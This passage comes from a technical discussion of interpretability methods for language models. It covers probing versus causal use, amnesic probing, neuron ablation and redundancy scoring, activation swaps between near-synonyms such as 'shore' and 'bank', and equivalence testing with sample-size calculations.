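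### Information a model encodes and information it uses

A probe shows what information can be read from activations, not whether the model uses it. Ait Hou and Hwa nevertheless cite the sense-blind neurons' 42% probe accuracy as evidence that these neurons have a small causal impact. Antverg and Belinkov had already found that the neurons best suited to a probe only partly overlap with the neurons the model uses.

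Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed a method for testing use in *Amnesic Probing*. They worked mainly with BERT and properties such as part of speech:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's representations.
2. Project out the directions the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.
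4. Let the model continue from the altered representations, and measure how much worse it predicts words.

They compared this with removing equally many random directions. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels back to see whether it recovered. The main result was that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much the model's performance dropped when that property was removed. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control. Removing information about where a phrase starts or ends did hardly any damage, although probes could read it from the representations.

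The method may not remove the right information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier is likely to use features that only correlate with the property, even under favourable conditions. Projecting out the classifier's directions can then destroy useful information and leave some information about the property in place. Any of it that is encoded nonlinearly would also survive.

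Word identity would be an especially hard case because a linear classifier for 407 words can use up to 406 independent directions. GPT-2's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so a single round could remove more than half of them.

Even if an ablation removed word identity perfectly, a collapse in sense accuracy wouldn't show that the model uses the word's identity to find its sense. If the activations represent "bank in the sense of a lender" differently from other lender words, they also identify the word, so removing every trace of identity would remove that representation too. To test the causal claim, one has to change the word's identity while keeping the meaning the same.

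### Experiments that could decide

The simplest improvement is to run the proposed test on larger and larger groups of form detectors. An experimenter could remove the top 50, 100, 200 and so on in each layer, and plot sense accuracy against the number removed. If the neurons are redundant, accuracy should hold steady and then drop steeply, whereas if each makes its own contribution, accuracy should fall from the start. Removing enough neurons of any kind will eventually break the model, so only the gap between this curve and one for matched controls would count as evidence.

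Gong and colleagues' method could make the search for redundant neurons more efficient. After removing a group $S$, it scores every other component $u$ by how much its importance has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. For small changes, it is about twice the KL divergence. In the toy network, ablating either neuron alone would have no effect, but ablating it once the other was gone would have a large effect. Gong and colleagues tested the method on attention heads, where it found GPT-2's backup heads much more reliably than the best score from the intact model. Applying it to neurons would require many more runs, since GPT-2 has far more neurons than heads.

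The missing test of the lexical identity subspace would need two further checks. The first is to train fresh probes on later layers after removing the subspace, to check that information about the word's identity hasn't reached them by another route. The second, if sense accuracy falls, is to repeat the intervention without the parts of each direction that have no effect on later components. If the drop then disappears, that would suggest an artefact like the one in Makelov and colleagues' example.

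Swapping identity between synonyms could separate the word from its meaning most cleanly. "Shore" is close to "bank" in the riverside sense but not in the lender sense. One could therefore take the activations of the form detectors for both words from a sentence with "shore", and insert them at "bank" in a riverside sentence and in a lender sentence. The possible explanations predict different results:

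| Explanation | Riverside sentence | Lender sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses these neurons' word signal to choose the sense | Little change | "Loan" loses ground to "river" |
| The neurons only register the word | Little change | Little change |
| The swap does general damage | Worse predictions | Worse predictions |

"Shore" and "bank" aren't perfect synonyms, so the experimenter should first swap the words themselves in the text. If the intact model's preference between "loan" and "river" changes little in riverside sentences and a lot in lender sentences, the pair is suitable. That change also shows how large an effect swapping the activations could have if those neurons carried all of the word signal.

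A non-significant result in any of these experiments would not show that the effect is zero, because a small test could miss a drop of 3 points. An equivalence test instead assumes that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, such as 2 points of sense accuracy, a quarter of the drop from removing sense-selective neurons. The researcher can then claim equivalence at the usual 5% level only if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

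Whether the experiment can establish equivalence depends heavily on the number of sentences. Suppose the ablation changes the outcome in 4% of sentences, about equally often for better and for worse. With $n$ independent sentences, the standard error of the change in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.04/n}$. For 100 sentences, the 90% interval extends 3.3 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed change of zero couldn't establish equivalence. For 1,000 sentences, it extends about 1 point, so an observed drop of 0.5 points could establish equivalence. Sentences with the same word aren't independent, so the interval should be calculated by resampling words, keeping each word's sentences together, and the experiment would probably need more than 1,000 sentences.
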